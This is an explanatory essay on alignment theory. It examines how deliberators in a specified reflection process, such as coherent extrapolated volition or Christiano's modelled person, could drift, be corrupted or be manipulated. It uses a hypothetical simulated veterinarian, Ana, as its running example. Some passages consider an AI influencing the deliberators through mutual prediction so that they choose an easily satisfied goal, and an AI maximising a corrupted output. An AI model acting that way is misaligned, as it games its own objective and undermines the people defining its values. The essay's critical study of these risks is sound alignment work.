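# Value drift, corruption and manipulation inside specified deliberation processes

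## What is a specified deliberation process, and how can it go wrong?

A specified deliberation process is a described procedure for reflection whose output a powerful AI is meant to use to decide what to aim at. The description fixes who does the thinking, where, with what tools and for how long, but not what they will conclude. The thinkers, called deliberators, could be living people, but much of the debate concerns copies or computer models of people, who could think for centuries inside a simulation. Nobody has run such a process with a human mind in it, so the arguments for and against it rest on thought experiments, most of them in essays, forum posts and comment threads. Experiments on real people or on language models are relevant only by analogy.

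The idea belongs to a broader approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. According to the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* entry, a designer who takes this approach does not specify an AI's values directly, but refers to something that determines them, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano puts it in one line in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a post on a reference site about AI alignment:

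U(w) = how highly I would rate the world w after an idealized process of reflection.

Here w is a possible world and U(w) is the score the AI tries to make high. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining the "idealized process of reflection".

### Why not write the values down?

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave an early argument against programming a machine with a fixed list of values. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Suppose a programmer copies ten of them into a machine. The copies will be slightly wrong, and the other drives will be missing. If liberty is one of the missing drives, the machine will keep people from harm but take away their liberty. Yudkowsky also worried that a list fixed today would make today's mistakes permanent. People once regarded slavery as a normal institution, and some present practice may look as bad to our descendants.

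Yudkowsky's alternative begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in an obvious sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition. Fred would agree to the correction as soon as he learned one fact, where the diamond is.

If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, he would need years of education before he could say what program he wanted a powerful AI to run. He would also have to answer moral questions that he cannot yet ask. Different possible future Freds would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them as himself. Yudkowsky calls the gap between today's Fred and the result "distance". At short distance, Fred would readily agree if someone explained the result to him. At medium distance, he would first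 need long education and argument, and at long distance, the result is incomprehensible to him. Indirect normativity looks like common sense in the diamond example, but its interesting uses are all at greater distances, where Fred has to change a good deal before he can answer.

### Describing the finished thinker, or describing the thinking

An endpoint specification describes the ideal thinker but not how the thinker came to be that way. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, says that the AI should do what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and knew themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. In a process specification, the designer starts with a particular person as she is on a particular day, gives her specified tools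 and a set amount of time, and uses whatever she writes down.

An endpoint specification can fail because the AI misreads it, or because there are several fully informed versions of Fred who disagree. A process can fail because the thinker gets worse along the way, which can't happen in an endpoint specification because it has no sequence of states. Each state in a process grows out of the one before, so the thinker carries a mistake made in year 40 into year 41.

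A specified deliberation process has to guard against bad influence, which a description of an ideal endpoint can rule out by assumption. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, for example, allows the idealized thinker more time to consider arguments "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". The designer of a process has to meet that condition by choosing surroundings, companions and checks, without knowing beforehand which arguments are dangerous.

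This does not make endpoints the safer choice. To work out what a fully informed Fred would say, an AI needs some procedure for getting from the real Fred to the informed one. Yudkowsky says he must define such a procedure, which he calls the "dynamic", before he can extrapolate a volition. Someone who specifies only the endpoint leaves the AI to choose that procedure.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

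Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), mixes the two forms. The AI should act on what humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It starts with information about people's actual minds, predicts how their wishes would develop, and then looks for agreement among the predicted wishes.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, self-contradictory one held by 60%. In his first version of the rules, preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about, and the further an extrapolated person has moved from the present one, the less weight that person's positive commands carry compared with warnings. If the predictions become too chaotic,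 a young AI of this kind should suspend itself, shut down in an orderly way or call a programmer rather than guess.

The phrase about being the people we wished we were makes a person's own wish about how to grow the standard for judging how that person changes. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Extrapolating that hope gives a later Fred who is horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

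The phrase about growing up together means that the extrapolation includes a history of people interacting. Yudkowsky thought people become kinder partly through one another, so he wanted the AI to model their interactions too, and not just extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell. He also saw that interaction has hazards, and added that the extrapolation might exclude some of the ways ideas spread. His example was the most appealing trash-talk television show.

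Yudkowsky also meant CEV to be only a starting point. The extrapolated people could replace the procedure with a better one or decide that they did not want this kind of AI, which he considered a built-in escape hatch.

### Christiano's modelled person

Eight years later, Christiano (2012) tried to define such a goal precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He claimed to have the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restriction would not obviously cause a disaster, but he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. His short announcement, *Formalizing value extrapolation* (Christiano, 2012), says more bluntly that you would not want to run an AI with these values, but that precision lets critics say exactly what is wrong.

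The design has three parts. The first, H, is a mathematical model of a particular person. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes H as the simplest system that matches high-resolution data collected about a real person. The second part, T, is an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory. Christiano says that T could be defined as a Turing machine with an input tape, or as the programming language Python with unlimited memory. H can use T to run any program, including copies of H and simulations of whole worlds. The third part, U, is the output, which the AI tries to make as large as possible.

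In the discussion under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano says the process probably just outputs a number, which the AI tries to control. Summaries usually say, less exactly, that the modelled person reports a utility function, a rule that scores possible worlds. The person inside can still define the number by a long computation that refers to the outside world and scores what the AI does there. For instance, the computation could reward the AI for replacing itself with a different sort of agent.

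The AI does not have to run the process and only needs to reason about what it would output, as one can know that a long calculation has an even result without finishing it. Christiano hoped that an AI able to reason as well as people can would conclude, as they do, that the modelled person would disapprove of torture, and would therefore avoid it. One commenter doubted this and gave the example of designers who define H through a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can in practice recover the original. People would still be confident that the person disapproves of torture, but the AI could not infer this from the formal definition. Christiano replied that the AI could use humans' own models of one another, or ask. The commenter did not see how it could ask when nobody can yet formalise what "torture" means.

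Christiano proposed such an elaborate process so that people who fear a catastrophe from AI could spend their effort on preventing it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. A critic in the thread thought this was superficial, since researchers may as well work on the problem now as leave it to simulated people on hardware that does not exist. Later designs, including HCH and QACI, kept the modelled person but changed the schedule. In HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of the same person. QACI uses the answer someone would have given after a fixed interval if they had been given a different question.

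### Ana's thousand years

A hypothetical example makes the ways of failing easier to tell apart. Designers scan the brain of Ana, a 45-year-old veterinarian, and place the model in a simulated house with a library and a very fast computer. The simulated Ana has a thousand years to decide what a powerful AI should do with the future, and the AI will take what she writes at the end as its goal.

In year 60, Ana reads some neuroscience, concludes that crabs feel pain, and begins to give their suffering moral weight. She can point to the evidence, and she would probably have accepted it when she entered the process. This is the kind of change the process exists to produce.

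But the house has no animals, and Ana had cared about animals partly because she handled them every day. By year 400 she thinks of them only as a factor in her calculations, and by year 700 she gives them almost no weight. She never heard an argument against caring about them, and nobody wanted her to stop. This is value drift, a change in a deliberator's values that builds up during the process without good reasons and without anyone intending it.

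Corruption is any change, whatever its cause, that makes a deliberator's values or judgement worse by the standard in use. It can happen quickly. Suppose that in year 500 Ana has the computer adjust her surroundings, and then her moods, so that she is always cheerful. Within a few months she has lost patience with upsetting thoughts and no longer checks conclusions she likes. Drift counts as corruption when the new values are worse than the old ones by that standard, so a change only in her taste in music probably would not count.

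Manipulation occurs when a person or an optimising system corrupts the deliberator to serve its own aim. Suppose the designer wants a future full of cheap meat and quietly removes every book on the moral standing of animals from the library. Ana again ends up giving animals almost no weight. Her final message may be word for word what she would have written if she had drifted to that view on her own, so an inspector who sees only the message cannot tell whether she drifted or was manipulated.

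These risks grow with the length of the deliberation. If each year brought an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a lasting change for the worse, Ana would have about a 37% chance of avoiding one for the whole thousand years. The rate is made up, and a sensible Ana might notice and undo some changes. But a yearly risk that few people would worry about in an ordinary life can make a lasting change for the worse more likely than not over a thousand years.

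### Where the pressure comes from

Much of what can go wrong starts with the person deliberating. In the thread under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one commenter imagined being shut in a box for life to answer a moral question, growing resentful, perhaps falling ill after ten years and then giving the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would first build a very pleasant place to live and a community to work with. The same commenter objected that the person might start with an attractive companion, slide into artificial pleasure and put off the problem forever. Another commenter pointed out that the first person would have to organise a whole society and keep its values and their own from drifting, and judged this "far too hard for one person". Christiano also expected some change in the person's views. Anyone who finds an infinitely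 powerful computer on the desk will realise that the situation is hypothetical, and he thought this discovery would change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter.

Once Ana deliberates with others, ideas can spread among them. If she deliberates with copies of herself and one copy accepts a bad argument, the rest probably will too, because they share her blind spots.

Even a designer with the best intentions influences Ana's deliberation by choosing her, the house, the library and the wording of the question. Yudkowsky conceded that CEV has the same problem, since different acceptable starting procedures might settle into different final ones, each the best by its own criterion. He accepted this as long as the result was a good place to live, but he wanted to rule out designers deliberately seeking an advantage. His test was to ask what advice he would give to programmers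 whose values he abhorred, if they honestly wanted to avoid ruining the future, and then to follow that advice himself.

The least familiar pressure comes from the AI that will use the answer. The AI acts to make a number as high as possible, and Ana decides how that number is defined. If she tries to predict the AI while it predicts her, its behavior can influence what she writes even though they exchange no messages. A commenter on Christiano's post feared that the AI could get the modelled person to choose an easily satisfied definition this way, and came to see this as a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole. Another commenter replied that the process should take no input from the AI and should exclude any simulation of it until the people inside can handle one.

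### Why a mistake would be hard to catch

Voters can remove a bad government and courts can overturn their own precedents. Mistakes in the designs above could be harder to undo, because an AI that may be stronger than any institution acts on the deliberators' conclusion. CEV allows for revision, but the same extrapolated people decide what to revise. If they have become worse in a way they cannot see, they will approve of the procedure that made them worse. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano accepted that a process entrusted with the entire future has to meet a much higher bar than one that only judges the consequences of actions today. He suggested having the reflection rate the AI's possible actions instead of whole worlds, partly because people might have to become very different before they could evaluate a world.

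There is also no independent way to check the result. An engineer can test a bridge design against a load, but we can assess Ana's conclusion only by human judgement, which her thousand years were supposed to improve. Yudkowsky considered a version of this problem, the complaint that people are too rotten to extrapolate. He answered that anyone who complains has some picture of something better, and that this picture came from a human mind.

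Outsiders also cannot judge the result by whether it appals them. Yudkowsky thought that if Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery had been a mistake. He expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people now. His general rule was to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do, but he had not decided whether that required a "last judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and says yes or no.

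## What separates a corrupted conclusion from a justified change of mind?

Suppose the designers save a copy of Ana every ten years and promise to restore an earlier copy if she goes wrong. To keep the promise, they have to know what counts as going wrong. If they restore her whenever her values change, they undo the fading of her concern for animals but also what she learned about crabs, and she leaves the house with the values she brought into it. Other safeguards have the same problem. A designer who screens the library has to decide which books are dangerous and which are merely persuasive. One who compares several copies of Ana has to decide whether the odd one out has lost her judgement or noticed something the rest missed. Even a time limit relies on a guess that late changes are more often bad than good.

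In the hard cases, a person disagrees with their earlier self about what a good reason is, so asking whether they had good reasons for changing their mind doesn't settle whether the change was justified.

### Galaxy Joe, the novel and the machine

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines cases of this kind in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He starts from a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which holds that something is valuable for a person because that person would favour it after some idealizing procedure, such as learning all the facts or reflecting for a very long time. This had been roughly his own best guess about ethics. The view leaves room for mistakes without requiring moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. In two of his examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot with no feelings, and Harriet has a sadistic wish to see her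 co-worker fail, but wishes she didn't have it.

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into one particular place in its design. We can check whether new knowledge has corrupted Clippy by comparing the goal before and after. A person's values are tangled up with their beliefs and habits instead of being written in one place, and the idealizing procedure is supposed to turn all of this into something as definite as Clippy's goal. On this view, a person's values are whatever the procedure produces, and there is no independent truth about value. Designers therefore can't require the procedure to leave a person's values alone, or check its output against such a truth.

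Carlsmith suspects that a person would need a mind far beyond any human one to know everything relevant to a choice. So he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, "galaxy Joe", who shows him his ideal world. In it, patterns of light bounce among tiny mirror-like machines, computing something that humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz, but when Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can at least see. Galaxy Joe tells him this would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity". The example stipulates that Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same enhancement. He still doesn't know whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or has become an alien that started out as Joe.

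Much smaller changes raise the same doubt. A novel might regularly turn its readers into egoists, who ultimately care only about themselves, without containing any falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too may call it brainwashing before reading it, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes.

Carlsmith's other example is an experience machine that induces bliss. People who spend time in it come to regard that time as the highest good, because the machine sends strong reward signals to their brains. These are the same kind of signals that travel, good food and love produce. Someone who now ranks other things above pleasure learns that he would change his mind too if he used the machine. He could describe the change as an addiction, or as finding out how good the experience really is.

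The converted reader's approval doesn't show whether her change of mind was justified, because she would approve even if it were corrupted, just as the artificially cheerful Ana would. Predicting the change doesn't show this either. The altruist already knows what she will think after reading the novel, but she still has to decide whether to read it.

### Would any message have worked?

Carlsmith considers a test that came out of a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman. Under this test, a method of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever claim it was used to support. If Bob, a fiery orator, can convince people of anything, their agreement with him is no sign that he is right. The same goes for beliefs implanted by a pattern of pixels that can make viewers believe anything.

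Carlsmith thinks the test fails, partly because it flags too much. People grow attached to the town and family they happen to have, and would have grown just as attached to others, yet few would call this brainwashing. The test also fails to flag the egoist novel, which converts readers because of its content. If its author had argued for eating bricks, it would presumably have converted nobody. The same is true of any idea that takes over minds because of its content, including the traps that worry critics of long deliberation. Carlsmith adds that the usual reason for distrusting Bob is weaker here. Bob is a bad guide to arithmetic because his success has no connection with the truth about arithmetic, but a subjectivist doesn't believe in an independent truth about ultimate values.

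The test gives mixed results in Ana's case. Her change of mind about crabs passes, because she would not have changed it if the neuroscience had pointed the other way. The designer who removes books rightly fails, because he could push her towards many different views by the same means. Her drift also fails, because a long separation would probably have worn away her feeling for anything she was parted from. But Ana came to care about animals partly by handling them every day, and she might have come to care about orchids in the same way, so the test fails the way she gained the feeling as well as the way she lost it. The test is therefore useful as a warning sign, but it can't define corruption.

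### Where could a standard come from?

Carlsmith considers three possible sources of a standard for telling corruption from justified change: a procedure that is right whatever the person thinks of it, the person's actual attitudes toward different ways of changing, and the attitudes the person would have after being idealized.

He thinks the most promising universal procedure is to give people full information. It would correct Alfred's mistake about the puppy, and it seems to leave nothing out, because someone who knows every fact has all the information that could bear on a decision. But knowing every fact would take a galaxy-sized mind, which is vastly different from a human one. Few people deciding whether to put down a dog would consult a godlike creature that used to be the dog, and it isn't obvious why the human case should be different. The order of learning may also matter. Two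 people who read the same novel and have the same experience, but in opposite orders, may end up with different values.

Facts also don't settle conflicts between values. Philosophers often appeal to reflective equilibrium, the stable state a person reaches by adjusting principles and intuitions until they fit together. Reaching it still requires deciding how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. In physics, the right weight is whatever tends to produce accurate theories. Carlsmith doubts that ethics should use the same weight if there is no independent truth for ethical theories to describe.

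The philosopher David Enoch made a related complaint in 2005, which Sobel (2009) sets out and answers in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Enoch argues that, in the same way, anyone who wants to improve people's desires before consulting them seems to assume that there is already a right answer, independent of those desires.

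Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream tasting. Testers who want to know which flavour a woman likes best may ask her to cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order, and check that toothpaste isn't spoiling the first spoonful. They don't need to know her favourite in advance and can run the test blind. They only want her to have an accurate impression of how each flavour tastes to her, which is a fact about experience and not yet about value. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture of its object is, in a sense, not a desire for that object as it really is.

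On this account, designers can treat a change of mind as justified if it comes from seeing the options more accurately. The censored library fails that test because it distorts the reader's view of the options, as toothpaste distorts taste. The account helps less with the egoist novel, which misdescribes nothing. The comparison with tasting also assumes that the taster's palate stays much the same, but a thousand years of reflection may change the standards a person judges by.

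A designer could instead ask Ana how she wants to change. Yudkowsky does something like this when he uses Fred's hope of hating nobody to keep the killing of Steve out of Fred's volition. Carlsmith objects that people are often torn about how they want to change. Telling them to use the best method to decide is like telling a group that can't agree on voting rules to hold a vote under the best rules. Their answers might also depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast. He also asks why wishes about wishes should outrank other wishes. Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and wants not to want it, and the designer needs a reason to let the second desire erase the first.

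This approach also leaves no way to criticize a person's present views about reflection. Some people would choose a procedure that locks in their beliefs before they have learned much. Others would willingly look at the whirling pixels, and if Ana were one of them, the designer would have to accept the result as justified.

Saying that such people would choose better if they thought about it more doesn't settle the matter, because they would have to do that thinking under some procedure, and the choice of procedure is in dispute. Requiring only that a procedure produce people who approve of it would rule out almost nothing. Carlsmith points out that someone who can brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips can probably also make him describe the brainwashing as seeing the light.

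Adding supervisors doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, taking each step only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about it for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

The regress is a bigger problem for a definition than for a practical choice, and Carlsmith sets aside whether some process would at least improve on a person's present judgement. A commenter on the essay suggested taking small steps, each approved at the stage before it, starting with obvious improvements such as removing the risk of extinction. The commenter admitted that the obvious improvements soon run out, and that even simple ones can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

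Carlsmith also thinks that a vague standard can still rule things out. His plausible idealized selves may disagree about a lot, but none of them wants to spend everything on eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing that would be a mistake for him. Where they disagree, he thinks a person has to choose which advisers to trust and can't simply discover the answer. A designer could use this argument to justify screening out outcomes that nearly every plausible version of Ana rejects, but not to decide what to do about galaxy Joe's machines.

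### Does the wiser self have authority?

Even if Ana becomes wiser by every available test, the Ana who entered the house can ask why she should accept what her later self says. Philosophers argued about this in the 1990s because an influential theory held that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called that approach unworkable. One of his examples, which he recalled in 2009, is the first kiss. A fully informed adviser would have to know what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like, but after several kisses, nobody can experience another as someone who has never been kissed would. Sobel considered wiping the adviser's memory between experiences, but that brings its own problems.

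In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author asked which of Sobel's objections also threaten CEV. One is that a person's informed views would differ from one time to another, so the informed versions of her acting as advisers would disagree. Another is that an adviser who has known a near-perfect life might decide that the original person is so limited she would be better off dead, much as people might judge their own lives after severe brain damage. The post suggests simulating versions of the person from different starting times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade. This gives the advisers a way to reach one answer, but the two writers concede that it may not stop them from despising the original. They also point out that if most of the paths drive the person insane, insane members would dominate the vote in a randomly chosen parliament. Somebody would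 have to select the members and would need a way to tell which were sane.

Connie Rosati questioned the adviser's authority more directly in a 1995 article. In a review of it, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal adviser has to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, which takes empathy. If the woman herself has no empathy, she has no more reason to be moved by the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate has to order the pie that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would want.

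Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. Living a life of sympathetic attention to others, or one of stubborn insensitivity, makes someone a different sort of person, whereas eating liquorice ice cream doesn't alter her tastes. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own from which to prefer either.

Norlin is not persuaded that Rosati has shown such a being to be impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only to theories in which the adviser knows everything about the options. Even Rosati might accept an adviser who knew only what the person herself was capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting personal ideals among a person's motives, even when they conflict with her other motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder,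 she has a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic adviser, but this answer doesn't help if she has no such ideal.

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) limits what a fully informed self could reasonably want a person to want, based on the information that self could reliably convey to the person. A designer could adopt a similar rule, accepting only conclusions that Ana could explain to herself as she was before the deliberation. Galaxy Joe would fail because he admits that he can't explain the appeal of his world. But the rule would also reject any real discovery at what Yudkowsky calls long distance, and it would accept the egoist novel's message, which is easy to convey.

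The essayist Gwern, who reconstructed Sobel's argument step by step, rejects its demand for perfection. *Against utilitarianism* points out that an agent following any moral theory can sometimes go wrong, so the possibility of error can't be enough to refute one theory. Gwern also dismisses the worry that an ideal adviser might go insane, as a human weakness that a sufficiently powerful mind need not share. The point about error also applies to specified deliberation processes, but the point about insanity doesn't, because the deliberators are models of human beings and start with human weaknesses.

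### Can a process that might fail define our values?

How much an occasional error matters depends on what the process is for. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that indirect normativity can't serve as a definition of human values because we already know how it could fail. Social pressures among the idealized people could turn bad, or their surroundings could twist them in ways nobody predicted. We can say from outside the process that certain precautions should prevent these failures but might not. Yet if our values were whatever the process produced, none of this would count as failure, and a conclusion people reached through bullying would be correct by definition. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong must be relying on some other standard. Armstrong wants to understand that standard well enough to automate checking against it and make that check part of the definition.

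One reply is that the people inside the process can take the outside view too. They can develop a theory of what goes wrong, and quarantine and study parts of the process, so they can prevent any failure they anticipate. Armstrong answered that this leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the failures himself, but other people inside the process might not think of them, or might do so only after altering themselves. Including many different people would add foresight, but also more social dynamics that could go wrong. Another participant suggested that designers need only make sure the deliberators know a core set of considerations at the start, and can leave the rest to them. Armstrong agreed, but added that a theory of human values would be a direct way to supply some of that core.

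A better reply is that the process is a method of finding out what is valuable for a person, not a definition of it. This is how crazy88 and the co-author understand CEV. They say that a definition has to be right in every case, while a method only has to be accurate enough. A doctor can use a thermometer while knowing several ways it misreads. On this view, Armstrong's failures are misreadings, and the aim is to make them as rare as possible.

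The reply has two problems, though. It assumes that there is something for the process to find out, which brings back Carlsmith's question about where the standard comes from. Also, in Christiano's formula the output of the process is the AI's goal, rather than evidence about it. The designers may regard a corrupted output as a bad measurement, but the AI will still maximise it. To benefit from the distinction, they would have to build an AI whose goal allows for the process to be wrong.

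### What realists and anti-realists lose to drift

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, so there is something for deliberators to find, and anti-realists deny this. The two sides also measure the damage from value drift differently.

Christiano has described the problem of drift by saying that society's values will change over time and that people have preferences about how they change. Wei Dai objected that this wording assumes anti-realism. Dai compared it to saying that mathematicians' beliefs will change over time and that mathematicians have preferences about how they change. Many mathematicians would protest that they want true beliefs, and that their preferences about how their beliefs should change are only their best guesses about how to reach the truth.

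Dai thought the anti-realist wording made the problem look easier, and failure less serious, than they may be. An AI can follow people's preferences about how their values change if those preferences are the only standard. But if some values are correct, the AI may have to help people discover which, and that could require solving difficult philosophical problems. A future that pursues the wrong values would then be a terrible loss, whereas if no values are correct, people whose values have drifted in an unwelcome direction at least get a future built on values that are still theirs.

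An anti-realist can still regard drift as a disaster. In Christiano's sketch of the argument, people may care mainly about their own particular values, or human values may be robust against the kinds of change that occur in nature but fragile under new ones. People might also accept past changes because those changes produced their present values, without accepting new kinds of change. Dai asked whether he would say that people who don't care about value drift lose nothing when their values drift.

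Carlsmith once hoped to avoid deciding whether idealized people discover the moral truth or create it. If they always discover it, idealizing is the way to find it. If they sometimes miss it, they still have no better method. If their attitudes create it, they can't be wrong about it. In a reply to a comment on his essay, he said he had become more sceptical of this argument because he no longer thinks "just do your idealization procedure" describes one well-defined thing.

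The disagreement affects what a designer should do about Ana, whose final message gives animals almost no weight. If animals matter whatever anyone thinks, the message is false, and an AI that acts on it could do immense harm, however content Ana was with her reasoning. If only attitudes count, the damage depends on how far the message departs from what she wanted when she entered the house, including how she wanted to change. If she hadn't minded what became of her concern for animals, she might have lost nothing. An anti-realist who measures the loss this way has a straightforward reason to restore the values Ana had on the first day, while a realist has to consider that those values may have been wrong and that the drift may have corrected them by luck.

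## Can values drift when nobody is steering them?

Ana lost her concern for animals without hearing an argument against it or deciding to drop it. Whether a real deliberator would drift like this depends on how well human judgement works in unfamiliar surroundings and how often people notice and undo changes for the worse.

### Judgement far from home

In 2018 Wei Dai compared human values with image classifiers, programs that learn to label pictures from many examples. Classifiers suffer from distributional shift, which means their rules stop working on inputs of a different kind from those they learned on. A program that learned to recognise roads from daytime photographs may fail at night. Classifiers also have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has chosen or altered to make the program fail. A classifier can label a photograph of a bus as an ostrich after changes too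 small for a person to see.

Dai saw no reason to think that human value judgements are free of these weaknesses. The comparison with classifiers suggested that people may judge sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, with no clear boundary and bad judgement all around it. This was worse than Dai's earlier view that people have something like software bugs, which cause bad behavior in rare cases.

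A helpful AI could accidentally lead people into situations where their values are no longer reliable. It might give them power or new options faster than their moral development can keep up, until their value judgments become essentially random. It might invent a pastime more addictive than any video game. Even finding out what people want most is risky, because a thorough search for whatever they rate highest will also find cases where their ratings are wrong.

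Ana's computer could run such a search for her. Suppose she judges possible futures well, except for one in 10,000 that she wildly overrates. If she considers ten futures, she will almost certainly not see one of these. But if the computer searches ten million and shows her the ones she would rate highest, about a thousand of the futures it searches will be ones she wildly overrates, and these will fill the top of the list. Ana's judgement is no worse than before, but the search has selected the futures she misjudges.

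One commenter asked how anyone's values could fail in this way. A classifier that calls a bus an ostrich is wrong about the bus, but what could a person's values be wrong about if they are themselves the standard? The commenter also expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Dai had no formal answer, but thought that some values are clearly less arbitrary than others. Values about familiar situations that people learned as children seem less arbitrary than a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain, and a random verdict on an alien situation seems more like the value caused by the cosmic ray.

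Dai partly accepted the point about indifference. People apply their values to mental models of the world, and if a situation is strange enough, they can't build a model to judge. But the process that builds the models may also have adversarial examples. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities fool the part of the mind that estimates how much good an action does. Even an anti-realist can call that a mistake, because the donor is wrong about what the charity achieves.

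Another commenter argued that if nobody can ever identify the cases where our values go wrong, the problem has no solution, and if we can identify them, our complete values already account for them. The second half of this argument overlooks how long identification can take. People do recognise their addictions, but often years later, and Ana might send her final message before she recognises hers.

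Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the analogy was weaker than it seems. He agreed that quick, intuitive value judgements would go badly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. But he argued that people can also reason explicitly and know the limits of their knowledge, so they should be able to recognise a strange case and distrust their first reaction. He added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in, whereas classifiers fail on pictures very close to the ones they learned from.

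Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can go wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion and reasons toward it, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Someone who notices the confusion may still not know which choice is safe. Dai thought people might eventually reach correct judgements through explicit reasoning, given enough time and friendly company, though perhaps only the few who are especially good at it. Dai also doubted that the check would withstand a deliberate attack by a powerful AI.

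Dai also wondered whether anyone had tried this kind of cross-checking in machines. Shah said that an adversarial example made for one neural network tends to fool networks with different designs too, so combining several mostly doesn't help. A second opinion is useful to the extent that it makes different errors from the first, but Ana's reasoning developed alongside her intuitions and is influenced by the same wishes.

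Shah's reply is strongest when the strangeness is obvious. Ana will certainly notice that galaxy Joe's world of tiny mirrors is an unusual proposal, and she will slow down. She is less likely to notice that she thought about animals a little less this year than last, because nothing strange happened in either year.

### Stopping in the wrong place

Ana has to stop deliberating at some point, and the natural time is when she reaches reflective equilibrium, meaning that her moral views are consistent and she has no urge to revise them. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Stuart Armstrong objects that this test is self-referential. Her original values start the process but play no part in the test that ends it. If something goes wrong on the way, she can pass the test with views that are stable, consistent and terrible.

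Errors also make it more likely that a person deliberating about her values stops too soon. Most mistakes leave her views in some tension, so she keeps thinking and may correct them, but if a mistake happens to make her views consistent, she stops. Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom. Balancing the two is hard, and dropping one makes it much easier to reach a consistent view. Once she has dropped it, none of her remaining values give her a reason to restore it.

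A commenter argued that dropping a value doesn't make a person more consistent, because the result conflicts with the morality she started from. In the commenter's view, she should replace an old value only with one that leads her to much the same judgments in the cases where the old one applied. If the two values later turned out to conflict, she could notice and fix this, as long as she remembered her old judgments and still cared about matching them.

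People can stop caring about something without any conflict between their values. A later comment in the same thread observed that most Westerners no longer honour their ancestors, although doing so would fit reasonably well with their other values. Honouring ancestors takes effort, and the ancestors cannot object when people stop. Ana's concern for animals is in a similar position, because it takes effort to keep up and there is no animal in the house to remind her.

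Armstrong's four kinds of remedy are to reduce the errors, settle most of the values in advance, stay close to the starting point, or learn what bad stopping points look like and avoid them. Settling the values in advance gives up much of the reason for having a process, and staying close to the start rules out the more distant discoveries. One commenter proposed that resolving a conflict should never make a person's morality simpler, which would prevent them from resolving it by dropping a value. Another replied with the case of someone who applies different moral rules to people of different races. Adopting a single set for everyone would simplify that person's morality, and few people would want to forbid it.

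Another participant, Kaj Sotala, doubted that values have a stopping point. Societies have never reached one, and if values are partly an adaptation to people's surroundings, they will keep changing as the surroundings do. Sotala suggested asking what we would like the process of change to look like instead of what final state we want. But an AI waiting for Ana's answer has to receive it on some particular day, and if her values never settle, the choice of day partly determines the answer.

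Once Ana makes copies of herself, the group's values can shift without any copy changing her mind. A commenter described two kinds of being that differ only in how fast they reproduce. In time the faster kind will vastly outnumber the slower, even if nobody dies. Suppose that copies of Ana who prefer mathematics to company increase 1% a year faster than the sociable ones. If the groups start out equal, the mathematicians will outnumber the others by about a thousand to one after 700 years, and will win any vote.

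### How much does self-correction help?

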